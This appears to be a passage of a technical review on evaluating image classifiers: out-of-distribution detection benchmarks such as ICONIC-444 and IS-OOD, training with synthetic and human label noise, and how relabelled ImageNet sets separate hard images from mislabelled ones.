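Some images of supposedly new classes show a known object. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes two ways this happens in test sets for ImageNet. In categorical contamination, the new class overlaps with a known one, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In incidental contamination, a known object appears in the picture, such as an airplane in a photograph labelled "sky". A system that answers "airplane" is right, but the test counts the answer as a failure to reject the image.

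A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share c of the new-class images really show known objects, and that the detector scores them like ordinary ID images. If its true AUROC is A and its true FPR95 is F, the measured values are

AUROC = (1 − c) · A + c/2, and FPR95 = (1 − c) · F + 0.95c.

With c = 20%, a true AUROC of 95% becomes 86%, and a true FPR95 of 20% becomes 35%. Even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 90% and an FPR95 of 19%. Contamination also favours classifiers that fail to recognise the airplane, because they are more likely to reject the picture, which is scored as correct.

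Two ImageNet test sets address the problem. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images in 637 classes, but its images come from ImageNet-21K. Developers often pretrain networks on ImageNet-21K, so a network may have already trained on the images that are meant to be new to it.

Galil and colleagues clean ImageNet-21K by removing every class that is broader or narrower than a known one ("bear" when "brown bear" is known), every class that usually appears together with a known one ("pool table" with "pool ball"), and duplicates such as a second "hen". They keep lookalikes such as the viceroy butterfly by default, but users whose applications can tolerate that confusion can drop them. These rules remove overlapping classes, but they miss individual images that happen to contain a known object,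 such as a picture of the sky with an airplane in it.

Only people looking at the pictures can catch that. They should inspect the whole set, or a random sample to estimate c, with the list of known classes in front of them. Checking only the images that a detector accepted would inflate its score, because this removes the contaminated images that count as errors and lower the score but keeps those that the detector rejected, which wrongly count as successes.

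### Difficulty levels for each classifier

Near and far give only two grades. Galil and colleagues create eleven, numbered 0 to 10, and they build them separately for each classifier. Their method works as follows:

1. Take 200 images of each new class, 150 for grading and 50 for testing.
2. Run the classifier on the 150 images and average its confidence, usually the MSP. This is the severity score of the class, s = (1/150) · Σ κ(x), where κ(x) is the confidence for image x.
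3. Sort all the new classes by s and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, from least to most confident.
4. Pick eleven windows at equal intervals, from the first (level 0) to the last (level 10), and measure AUROC on their test images.

A new class is hard if the classifier is confident about images of it. For all 525 classifiers, AUROC fell as the hardness level rose, to near chance at level 10. This decline mostly follows from the construction, because the method sorts classes by the same confidence it then tests. Using separate images for grading and testing at least keeps chance quirks of individual images out of the result. A classifier's AUROC at each level is more informative than the fact that it declines. ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer, had the highest AUROC at every level.

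Models trained by distillation were consistently better at detection than the same models trained without it, and more accurate classifiers also tended to be better detectors. The best version of CLIP, used without any training on ImageNet, beat 96% of the other models. The rankings of CLIP and the transformers need some caution, however, because classes missing from the list of answers can still appear in the training data. The test classes come from ImageNet-21K, a common pretraining set for vision transformers, and CLIP learned from captioned web pictures that surely included many of the same objects.

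Because each classifier has its own levels, level 8 can contain quinces for one and persimmons for another. Galil and colleagues argue that the levels still allow a fair comparison, and they do for comparing how well each classifier handles the new classes that are hard for it. But a shop owner who knows that customers will bring quinces needs both classifiers tested on quinces. The per-class scores from step 2 also help here, since they show which new fruits each classifier is most likely to accept.

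The levels also help in choosing a detector, because an average over all new classes would hide differences between levels. Galil and colleagues found that detection methods improve results more at some levels than at others, and that some methods make a given classifier worse at particular levels.

### A grid of semantic and covariate shift

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that there is no sharp point at which an image becomes new. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, grades ImageNet-21K images by how far they are from ImageNet, with separate grades for semantic shift (what the picture shows) and covariate shift (how it looks).

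The grading relies on CLIP, which turns texts and images into lists of numbers, called features, and gives similar features to texts and images that match. Long and colleagues multiply each feature f by a matrix W and split the result into two halves, the first being the semantic part and the second the covariate part. W is orthogonal, so it rotates the features without losing information.

They learn W from texts, because texts are easy to change in one respect at a time. Take "a photo of a fox", "a sketch of a fox" and "a photo of a boat". For the semantic half, training minimises

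L = d(fox photo, fox sketch) − d(fox photo, boat photo) + α,

where d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two features, and α is a fixed margin. This pulls the two foxes together and pushes the boat away. The covariate half gets the opposite treatment, so that the two photos end up close and the sketch far off. Since CLIP aligns texts with images, the same W can then split image features.

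The semantic shift of a test image x is its distance to the closest ImageNet image z in the semantic half,

D_sem(x) = min_z d(x_sem, z_sem),

and D_cov uses the other half in the same way. In practice, Long and colleagues take the tenth-closest image, to reduce noise. They divide each distance into eight intervals, which gives a grid of 64 cells for 11.6 million images.

The number of images per cell varies widely. The cell with the smallest semantic and covariate shifts has 472,201 images, the cell with the largest semantic and smallest covariate shift has 898, and the cell with the smallest semantic and largest covariate shift has none. In ImageNet-21K, pictures of unfamiliar things also tend to look unfamiliar. Long and colleagues therefore generated a second set, Syn-IS, with 5,000 images in every cell and 51 styles, from watercolour to papercut.

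They tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 and fitted a straight line to AUROC over the eight levels of each shift. The table gives the slopes in points of AUROC per level.

| Detector | Semantic, photographs | Semantic, generated | Covariate, photographs | Covariate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 6.64 | 3.30 | −2.18 | 1.71 |
| MSP | 5.59 | 2.33 | −1.95 | 0.23 |
| ASH | 5.56 | 3.52 | −1.73 | 0.75 |
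| ODIN | 5.26 | 2.71 | −0.46 | 0.72 |
| DICE | 4.52 | 2.96 | −1.29 | −0.13 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 2.71 | −1.98 | 2.91 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 2.85 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.83 | −1.03 |

ODIN, DICE, ASH and RankFeat alter the input or parts of the network before computing a confidence score. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, adjusting for the spread of the training features. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients, which are used to adjust the network during training.

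Long and colleagues report that AUROC on photographs rose by nearly 40% from the smallest to the largest semantic shift for most methods, with GradNorm and RankFeat as exceptions. The slopes show that these are percentage points. Over the seven steps, the fitted line rises by 39 points for MSP and 46 for KNN, but by only 25 for the Mahalanobis detector, 9 for GradNorm and 6 for RankFeat. On the generated images, GradNorm's slope is steeper than MSP's, so it is no longer an exception. Its flat curve on photographs may therefore be due to some feature of those photographs, such as many of them containing several objects, rather than a general insensitivity to semantic shift.

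A detector's semantic slope, which Long and colleagues treat as a sign of quality when steep, doesn't measure how well the detector handles the images nearest the known classes. On photographs, KNN has the steepest slope but a mean AUROC of 65.4%, while GradNorm has almost no slope and averages 70.1%. GradNorm may be the better choice for hard images, those close to the known classes.

They also conclude that covariate shift matters little, but on photographs KNN loses about 15 points over the seven steps and MSP loses about 14. The missing cells probably make both kinds of slope too small. Nearly all images with the largest covariate shift also have a large semantic shift, which makes them easier to detect and hides some of the harm their appearance does. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing cells along a single row or column. On generated images, a larger covariate shift made detection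 easier for five of the eight methods, perhaps because the detector rejects images such as papercuts for their unusual style.

### Networks as referees

Long and colleagues assume that CLIP has trained on enough data to assess all these images fairly. They checked the split by using each half alone to classify ImageNet pictures. The semantic half classified 67.5% of them correctly, close to the 70.1% for the full features. The covariate half classified only 7.3% correctly, but guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve 0.1%, so this half still contains some information about the class.

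The choice of model used to assign images to levels can favour some detectors. KNN and the grid both measure distances to the nearest ImageNet images, though with features from different networks, and this similarity may be one reason why KNN follows the semantic levels so closely. Long and colleagues suspect that GradNorm and RankFeat rely on low-level features that CLIP doesn't extract. If so, using a model that did extract them would assign the same images to different levels, and the curves for GradNorm and RankFeat might look less flat. A CLIP-based detector would have an even greater advantage than KNN, since it would share CLIP's errors.

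Using a single model to select test images can badly distort a comparison of classifiers. ImageNet-O, for example, consists of images of new classes that a ResNet-50 failed to detect with MSP. Galil and colleagues found that all the other models in their study did better on it than ResNet-50, and many did quite well. Because the images were selected for ResNet-50's failures, this result doesn't show that it is the worst detector of the 525 models. Galil and colleagues instead use each classifier to set the difficulty of its own test, which treats all classifiers alike but means they are no longer tested on the same images.

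Even the line between known and new classes depends on how similarity is measured. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) sorted classes from ImageNet and Places365 into in-distribution and out-of-distribution by their semantic similarity to the training classes. Different similarity measures produced benchmarks with different properties, and how well a detector appeared to work depended on the benchmark. An evaluator who uses a network to grade similarity should repeat the grading with a second, unrelated network and trust only the differences between detectors that appear under both.

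### ICONIC-444

People can also use a catalogue to grade new classes from near to far, without a neural network. Krumpl and colleagues did so for ICONIC-444, a set of 3.1 million images in 444 classes, 387 of them foods and the rest materials such as glass and stones. The objects fell one by one through an industrial sorting machine, where a camera photographed each once against a blue background. Each picture therefore shows a single object of a known kind, with no stray objects from other classes. The team cleaned the machine between classes and used classifiers to flag suspicious pictures for inspection.

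They defined four tasks, which differ in the classes that the classifier learns.

| Task | Known classes | Training images | Near classes | Near test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 9,400 | 380 | 190,000 |
| Wheat | 12 | 83,200 | 375 | 187,500 |
| Kernels | 29 | 365,300 | 358 | 179,000 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 291,600 | 63 | 31,500 |

All four tasks share a far group of 51 classes, an extreme group of 102,100 images from public collections such as ImageNet and Places365, and a synthetic group. Six more classes serve only to tune the detectors.

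The known, near and far images all come from the same machine, so moving from near to far changes the object but not the camera or background. The standard ImageNet sets lack this control. With 500 test images per near class, an evaluator can also report results for each one separately.

That is advisable, because "near" covers a wide range here. In every task, the known and near classes add up to 387, the number of food classes, so the near group evidently contains every food that the classifier hasn't learned. For the wheat classifier, this includes rye and barley, which closely resemble wheat, but also sweets and snacks. A single near score mixes results for similar and dissimilar foods. The evaluator could split the group using the catalogue's categories, putting other grains first, then other foods, then glass and stones.

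Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved, even for the far and extreme groups. The result applies most directly to devices such as sorting machines and the fruit scale. The detectors may rank differently on street photographs, which have many objects and changing light.

### ID accuracy and detection

Galil and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers are, on average, also better at detecting images of new classes. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues tested this more strictly by running 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Because the networks share the same architecture and training data, differences in network size can't explain any link between accuracy and detection.

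As ID accuracy increased, detection first improved and then got worse. Among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among more accurate networks, it was −0.08. The following table lists six of the networks, with AUROC and FPR95 averaged over all detectors and all eight test sets.

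| Training | ID accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest setting | 54.6 | 70.6 | 73.2 |
| Standard | 75.9 | 88.9 | 42.3 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 | 40.8 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 | 58.9 |
| timm A2 | 79.9 | 86.7 | 55.1 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 62.9 |

AugMix trains on mixtures of altered copies of a picture. CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another and mixes their labels. The timm A2 and TorchVision 2 recipes combine several such techniques with longer training. The TorchVision 2 network is the most accurate in the table but has the second-worst detection.

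With a correlation of −0.08, accuracy above the baseline is almost no use for predicting detection performance. The training method is a much better predictor. AugMix raises both accuracy and AUROC, while CutMix adds one more point of accuracy but lowers AUROC by ten points. Krumpl and colleagues found that CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the features into a smaller range and bring the logits of known and new images closer together, which makes the images harder for a detector to tell apart.

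The rise and fall appeared in the near, far, extreme and synthetic groups. The near group was the hardest overall, but the networks differed least on it and most on the extreme and synthetic groups, which should be easy. A network that does well on near images may therefore still fail to reject a handwritten digit, so evaluators have to test both ends of the scale.

The best detector also depends on the network. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the test group and 21% to the particular pairing of network and detector, more than to the network (10%) and the detector (7%) together. When they left out the near group, the pairing's share rose to about a third. ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large feature values, had an FPR95 of 16.8% on iNaturalist with the original ResNet-50 and 88.6% with TorchVision 2. Detectors based on distances or on broader feature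 statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, lost less performance. A preliminary check on four vision transformers gave similar results.

MSP also does worse when the known images are themselves hard. Its mean AUROC was 90.7% with ID images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but 67.7% with ones it had mislabelled. KNN fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%, and GRAM stayed at 89.7%. MSP would have trouble distinguishing a bruised apple that the fruit scale can't identify from a mango. The evaluator should therefore run several detectors on the exact network that the shop will use, and include bruised and oddly lit fruit among the ID images.

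## Training with wrong labels and testing on clean ones

Training a classifier with some wrong labels and testing it on clean ones measures how accurate it becomes despite the errors. The maker of a scale that identifies fruit would want to know this before relying on labels that busy shop staff type in.

### Running the test

The evaluator starts from a dataset with very few label errors, such as CIFAR-10 or MNIST. At each noise rate, say 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the evaluator changes that share of the training labels, trains the classifier from scratch and measures its accuracy on test images with their original labels. Every classifier in the comparison should get the same wrong labels. The evaluator repeats this with several random seeds, which determine the wrong labels and the network's starting weights, and plots mean accuracy against the noise rate.

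In *GRAIN*, Bui, Yao and Wang (2026) trained classifiers with randomly flipped labels, using ten seeds. The table gives mean accuracy (%) on clean test images, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Network and dataset | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.5 ± 0.3 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 73.3 ± 0.7 | 43.5 ± 0.8 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 82.5 ± 0.7 | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 2.2 |
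| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 63.7 ± 0.4 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 39.4 ± 0.6 | 19.4 ± 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 loses 4.6 points between 20% and 40% noise, 8.6 between 40% and 60%, and 29.8 between 60% and 80%. ResNet-32 is slightly ahead up to 60% noise but 2.8 points behind at 80%, so which network does better depends on the noise rate tested. Results also vary more between seeds as the noise increases. With a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±5.5 points for three runs and about ±1.6 for ten.

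Part of the drop in accuracy comes from having fewer correct labels. At 40% noise, only 30,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images keep their correct labels. An evaluator can measure this part of the drop by also training the network on those 30,000 images alone. The rest of the drop is due to the wrong labels.

### Why 40% noise can be mild or severe

Suppose a training set has 5,000 pictures of each of ten fruits, and 40% of each fruit's labels are wrong. Under uniform noise, 3,000 apples (60%) keep their label, and the other 2,000 are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 222 (4.4%) each. Under pair confusion, in which apples and pears swap labels, 3,000 apples still keep their label, but the other 2,000 (40%) are all labeled "pear".

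"Apple" is still the most common label for apples in both cases, so a classifier with unlimited data could learn the right answer. With limited data, pair confusion is much harder than uniform noise. A simple classifier might label a new apple by a vote among the 11 most similar training pictures, all of which show apples. Under pair confusion, "pear" wins the vote about 25% of the time. Under uniform noise, a wrong label gets more votes than "apple" only about 0.5% of the time, because the errors rarely fall on the same label.

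The two kinds of noise also differ in how much it takes before the true label is no longer the most common one. Under pair confusion, apples are labeled "apple" and "pear" equally often at 50% noise. Under uniform noise with ten classes, the true label remains the most common until noise reaches 90%.

### Generating instance-dependent noise

Unlike uniform noise and pair confusion, instance-dependent noise doesn't treat all apples alike. A widely copied recipe for it comes from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*. For an average noise rate τ and an image x with true class y, it works as follows:

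1. Draw a flip rate q for the image from a normal distribution with mean τ and standard deviation 0.1, restricted to values between 0 and 1.
2. For each true class, fill a table of weights with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. All images of that class share the table.
3. Multiply the image's list of numbers by the table for class y. This gives one score per class.
4. Set the score of the true class to minus infinity, so that it can't count as a wrong label.
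5. Turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and multiply them by q.
6. Give the true class the remaining probability, 1 − q.
7. Draw the training label from these probabilities.

For example, an apple image with q = 0.3 and scores of 1 for pear, 0 for banana and −1 for orange has a 70% chance of keeping its label. The label has a 20% chance of changing to pear, 7.3% to banana and 2.7% to orange. Another apple image has a different flip rate and different scores, so its most likely wrong label might be orange.

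The recipe is less realistic than its name suggests. Step 1 doesn't use the image, so a blurry apple is no more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one. The image affects only which wrong label it gets, and because the weights are random, a green apple may be more likely to be mislabeled as a banana than as a pear.

The scale of the pixel values matters too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 55. The softmax function turns a score difference of just 5 into odds of about 150 to 1, so nearly all of q goes to a single wrong class. The noise is then close to pair confusion, except that the partner class varies from image to image. At τ = 40%, about 16% of images have a flip rate above 50%, and for most of those, one particular wrong label is more likely than the true one. *A Second-Order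 Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) addresses a similar problem at average rates above 50% by capping the probability of each wrong label at 0.9 times that of the true label.

Other generators use the same name for different kinds of noise. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) trains a network on the clean data, uses its predictions during training to find the images most prone to mislabelling, and relabels them with the class the network confuses them with. The wrong labels therefore go to images that are hard for that particular network. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also uses a model's predictions, along with its uncertainty. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) divides the dataset into 50 groups and gives each its own random table of confusions. If the images are also assigned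 to groups at random, an image's content affects its label only through its class.

### Stated and actual noise rates

The stated noise rate may differ from the share of wrong labels. In one comparison, *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) defines the rate as the probability of replacing a label with any label, including the true one. If the replacements are uniform over ten classes, a stated 40% means 36% wrong labels. The gap was larger in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026), where stated instance-dependent rates of 20% and 40% changed about 13.4% and 26.7% of the labels. Redrawing the true label would account for only four percentage points of the gap at 40%, so most of it must come from the rest of the noise generator, which uses each image's distance from the average image of its class.

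At high noise rates, whether the task is possible can depend on whether a randomly drawn label can be the true one. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* tests uniform noise of up to 90% on CIFAR-10 and describes it as flips to any of the other classes. If that description is literal, all ten labels are equally likely for every image at the 90% rate, and a classifier can learn nothing from them. If the draw can return the true label, 19% of the labels are right and each wrong class gets 9%, so a classifier can still learn from them.

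A report should therefore give the share of labels that actually changed and a table of how often each true class received each label. For instance-dependent noise, it should also name the generator and its settings, because two generators can produce the same table while mislabelling very different images.

### Human errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared people's errors with these recipes. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They treated the original labels as correct and left the test sets unchanged.

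Wei and colleagues had 747 workers label the images for CIFAR-10N, with three workers per image, and made five training sets from the answers. "Aggregate" uses the majority vote, the three "Random" sets use one worker's answer per image, and "Worst" uses a wrong answer wherever at least one of the three workers gave one. Single answers were wrong about 18% of the time, and "Worst" reaches 40% noise because it deliberately selects wrong answers. All three workers gave the same label for 60.27% of the images and the correct label for 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 240 images.

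For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, first choosing among 20 broad groups and then among the classes in that group. The workers' class labels differ from the official ones for 40.20% of the images. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, several pictures of a man holding a flatfish are officially labelled "flatfish", but the workers chose "man".

The error rates also depend on how the researchers hired and checked the workers. Wei and colleagues set time limits and rejected only obvious spam. For CIFAR-10H, an earlier set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers set no time limit and removed careless participants, which left only about 5% of answers wrong.

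Wei and colleagues then tested whether the human errors depended on the image as well as its class. They used a trained network's features to sort the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures. If only the class mattered, all five groups of deer, for example, would have about the same mix of wrong labels. They compared these mixes with those produced by synthetic noise that had the same class-to-class confusion rates but ignored the image. The difference was highly significant for CIFAR-10N as a whole (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶) and significant for every class except automobiles. In CIFAR-100N, it was significant for about half of the classes. Wei and colleagues suggest that errors in the other half may depend only on the class, but each class has only 500 images across the five groups, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

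They also trained a ResNet-34 on both kinds of noise, five times each. The table gives its mean accuracy on clean test images.

| Training labels | Wrong labels (%) | Accuracy, human errors (%) | Accuracy, synthetic errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | About 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10N, Aggregate | 9.03 | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | 17.23 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 40.21 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
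| CIFAR-100, original | About 0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.20 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

Human errors in 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels lower accuracy by 5.2 points, almost as much as synthetic errors in 40% of them (6.2 points). The two columns share the same confusion rates between classes, so the extra drop must come from which images are mislabeled. On CIFAR-100, the difference is only 1.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Tests with synthetic noise that ignores the image can therefore badly underestimate the harm of human errors, though not always.

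### Memorisation and the choice of epoch

Networks tend to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the labels. Early on, learning that round red things are apples lowers the loss on thousands of pictures. A random wrong label doesn't fit such a pattern, so the network can match it only by memorising details of that one picture. After enough epochs (passes through the training set), a large network memorises many of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on clean test images usually falls.

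Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised wrong human labels more readily than synthetic ones. They counted a training image as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 95%. They attribute the difference to people making mistakes on misleading pictures. If most long green apples are labelled "pear", for example, the network can learn that mistake as a pattern. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) warns that late overfitting can still occur with losses that meet its own theoretical conditions for robustness to label noise.

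The stopping point can therefore decide which method looks better. Suppose one training method reaches 84% test accuracy after 20 epochs and falls to 70% by epoch 100, while another peaks at 81% and ends at 80%. The first method is 3 points ahead when each is measured at its best epoch, but 10 points behind when both are measured at the final epoch.

Researchers who report the best epoch on the clean test set use the test labels to select the model. This inflates the score a little, because the highest of 100 measurements is partly luck. The greater problem is that a developer with only noisy labels would have no such test set and couldn't know when to stop training. The first method's score would include 14 points that the developer might never get.

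The evaluator can instead choose the epoch using held-out training images with the same label noise. Xia and colleagues set aside 10% of the noisy training data for this. As with wrong test labels, uniform noise lowers the measured accuracies but keeps their order, so the evaluator would still stop at epoch 20. Structured noise can change the order, because a network scores higher if it has learned the same mistakes.

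For such noise, the evaluator can use a small clean validation set, separate from the test set and the same for every method, and state its size. The results then apply only to developers who can get that many clean labels. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the number of epochs in advance and report accuracy at the last one. Reporting both the final accuracy and the accuracy at the epoch chosen on validation data shows how much accuracy each method loses by memorising wrong labels.

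### Noise types at matched rates

Several training methods exploit the tendency of networks to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each on the images that have the smallest loss under the other, because those labels are assumed to be correct. DivideMix uses the loss to split the training set into probably clean and probably mislabelled images, then ignores the labels of the second group. ELR limits how much the network memorises labels late in training.

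Wei and colleagues' results show that the type of noise can determine whether such methods beat plain training. With the synthetic version of the "Worst" labels, plain training scored 86.7%, ahead of Co-Teaching (85.7%) and ELR (81.9%). With the human labels, which had the same noise rate and class confusions, plain training scored 77.7%, about 6 points behind both. A developer who tested only on synthetic noise would have rejected two methods that help with human errors.

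In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded CIFAR-10 images with frost, noise or other corruptions and had four classifiers label them. For each image, they used the label from one classifier chosen at random. They compared these labels with those from PL-IDN, an existing benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged images. In the results below, the networks trained on the undamaged images in both cases, so only the labels differ. The figures are percentage accuracies on clean test images, averaged over three seeds.

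| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate (%) | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 10.8 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Mild frost | 10.1 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Imperfect classifiers | 19.4 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Moderate snow | 19.4 | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
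| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

At noise rates of 10% to 20%, the source of the errors makes little difference. Near 48%, plain training loses only 3 to 4 points when the errors come from corrupted images, but Co-Teaching loses more than 20 and falls well behind plain training. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, even with three seeds. The DivideMix figures are harder to trust. DivideMix trails plain training by 15 points at 10.8% noise, but it scored about 95% with 18% human errors in Wei and colleagues' experiments, so something in the newer set-up may have lowered its accuracy.

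Islam and colleagues give two explanations for Co-Teaching's failure, and the one that fits better is that the classifiers overused one label. Under Gaussian noise, the four classifiers labeled so many images "frog" that the label's share rose from 10% to about 32%, and only 24% of the images with that label showed a frog. A network quickly learns to predict such a common label, which keeps the loss on these images low, so Co-Teaching selects them as clean. The other explanation is that the wrong labels look plausible for the corrupted images, as when a noisy picture of a bird resembles a frog among leaves. But Co-Teaching also failed when it trained on the undamaged pictures, in which the bird is easy to see.

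The failure seems to come more from the concentration of errors in one class than from how strongly the noise depends on the image. Islam and colleagues measure this dependence by how far each image's label probabilities are from the average for its class, so noise that depends only on the class scores 0. Labels from low-contrast images score 0.140 and labels from imperfect classifiers score 0.152, yet Co-Teaching does 23 points worse on the low-contrast set. An evaluator can check for concentrated errors by counting how many training images carry each label.

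## Telling hard images from wrongly labelled ones

The pattern of failures alone can't distinguish a wrongly labelled image from a hard one. If a picture of a pear is labelled "apple", every good classifier will appear to get it wrong, including future ones. Classifiers may also fail on a correctly labelled picture that is hard, such as one of an apple half hidden under a bag.

Wrong labels also limit the score. If a share π of the test labels name something that isn't in the picture, a classifier that always names something in the picture scores at most 1 − π. Roughly 11% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs researchers usually test on, are wrong, so a perfect classifier would score at most about 89%. It would lose further points on pictures that show objects from two classes whenever it named the one the label leaves out. An imperfect classifier can exceed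 the limit if it has learned the same mistakes from the training labels.

### Relabelled test sets

Separating the two causes requires labels more reliable than the originals. People have relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set twice. For ReaL, in 2020, Beyer and colleagues asked raters to accept or reject classes that a group of models had proposed for each image. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough effort, ReImageNet, in which seven trained annotators drew a box around every object of an ImageNet class that a viewer notices immediately. They worked on related classes together and revised unclear class definitions as they went. Their software showed them boxes suggested by an object detector and the 20 most likely classes according to an image-text model.

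Some labels took research to correct. For example, one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, which the annotators confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that 33.3% of the images show objects from several classes, and that 3.8% show no ImageNet class at all. An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), found no ImageNet class in about 5% of images.

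CIFAR-10H has about 50 human votes on the label of each CIFAR-10 test image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Haolin Guo) uses all three relabelings to check the original labels.

| Relabelling | Test set | A label is wrong if | Wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReImageNet | ImageNet validation | Its class is not among the boxed objects | 11.1 |
| ReaL | ImageNet validation | Raters did not accept its class | 15.7 |
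| CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10 test | Most people chose another class | 0.8 |

Guo treats duplicate ImageNet classes as equivalent and leaves out the 2% of images with an unsure annotation, which may explain why the ReImageNet figure is slightly below 12%.

The two ImageNet relabellings agree on 86% of images about whether the original label is right, largely because most labels are right under both. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one relabelling rejects, both reject only 3,008, or 31%. An evaluator should therefore check that any important conclusion holds under both. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were not wildlife experts and may have been influenced by the predictions they were shown. On difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they adopted its answer, in whole or in part, about half the time.

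### Failure screens on ImageNet

A failure screen builds a hard test set by keeping the images that chosen models get wrong. Wrong labels also cause repeated failure, though the designers of these screens assume that such failure marks a hard image. Guo measured how many wrongly labelled images these screens keep by applying them to ImageNet's validation set, where ReImageNet can serve as the ground truth.

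The study used 103 public classifiers: 67 networks trained with ImageNet labels, 22 image-text models such as CLIP, and 14 models that were pretrained on very large image collections. Guo built 482 screens from 66 of the 67 ImageNet-trained networks, varying how many classifiers had to fail and how many crops of the image each one received. The table shows four of these screens, each using only the standard central crop.

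| Images kept | Share of all images (%) | Wrong labels among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50 fails | 23.5 | 28 |
| At least 40 of 66 fail | 14.6 | 38 |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11.5 | 42 |
| All 66 fail | 3.8 | 61 |

A perfect classifier would score at most 39% on the strictest set, because the other 61% of its images are wrongly labelled. By ReaL's labels, 69% are wrongly labelled, so the maximum is 31%.

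Most of the remaining images in that set aren't hard in the intended sense either. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so some classifiers may have named a different one. Only 204 images (11%) are what the designer of a hard test set wants. They have a correct label and show a single labelled object, and none of the 66 classifiers names a class that is present.

Guo relates the quantities with the formula

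θ = πc / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of images that the screen keeps, θ is the share of wrong labels among those, and c is the share of all wrongly labelled images that the screen keeps. For the strictest screen, π = 11.1%, f = 3.8% and θ = 61%, so

c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 21%.

The corresponding share for correctly labelled images is (1 − θ)f / (1 − π) = 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%. A wrongly labelled image is about 12 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be misclassified by all 66 classifiers.

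The screen leaves out the other 79% of the wrongly labelled images because at least one of the 66 classifiers predicted the wrong label each was given. Someone who cleans a test set by inspecting only the images that every model misses will therefore leave most wrong labels in place.

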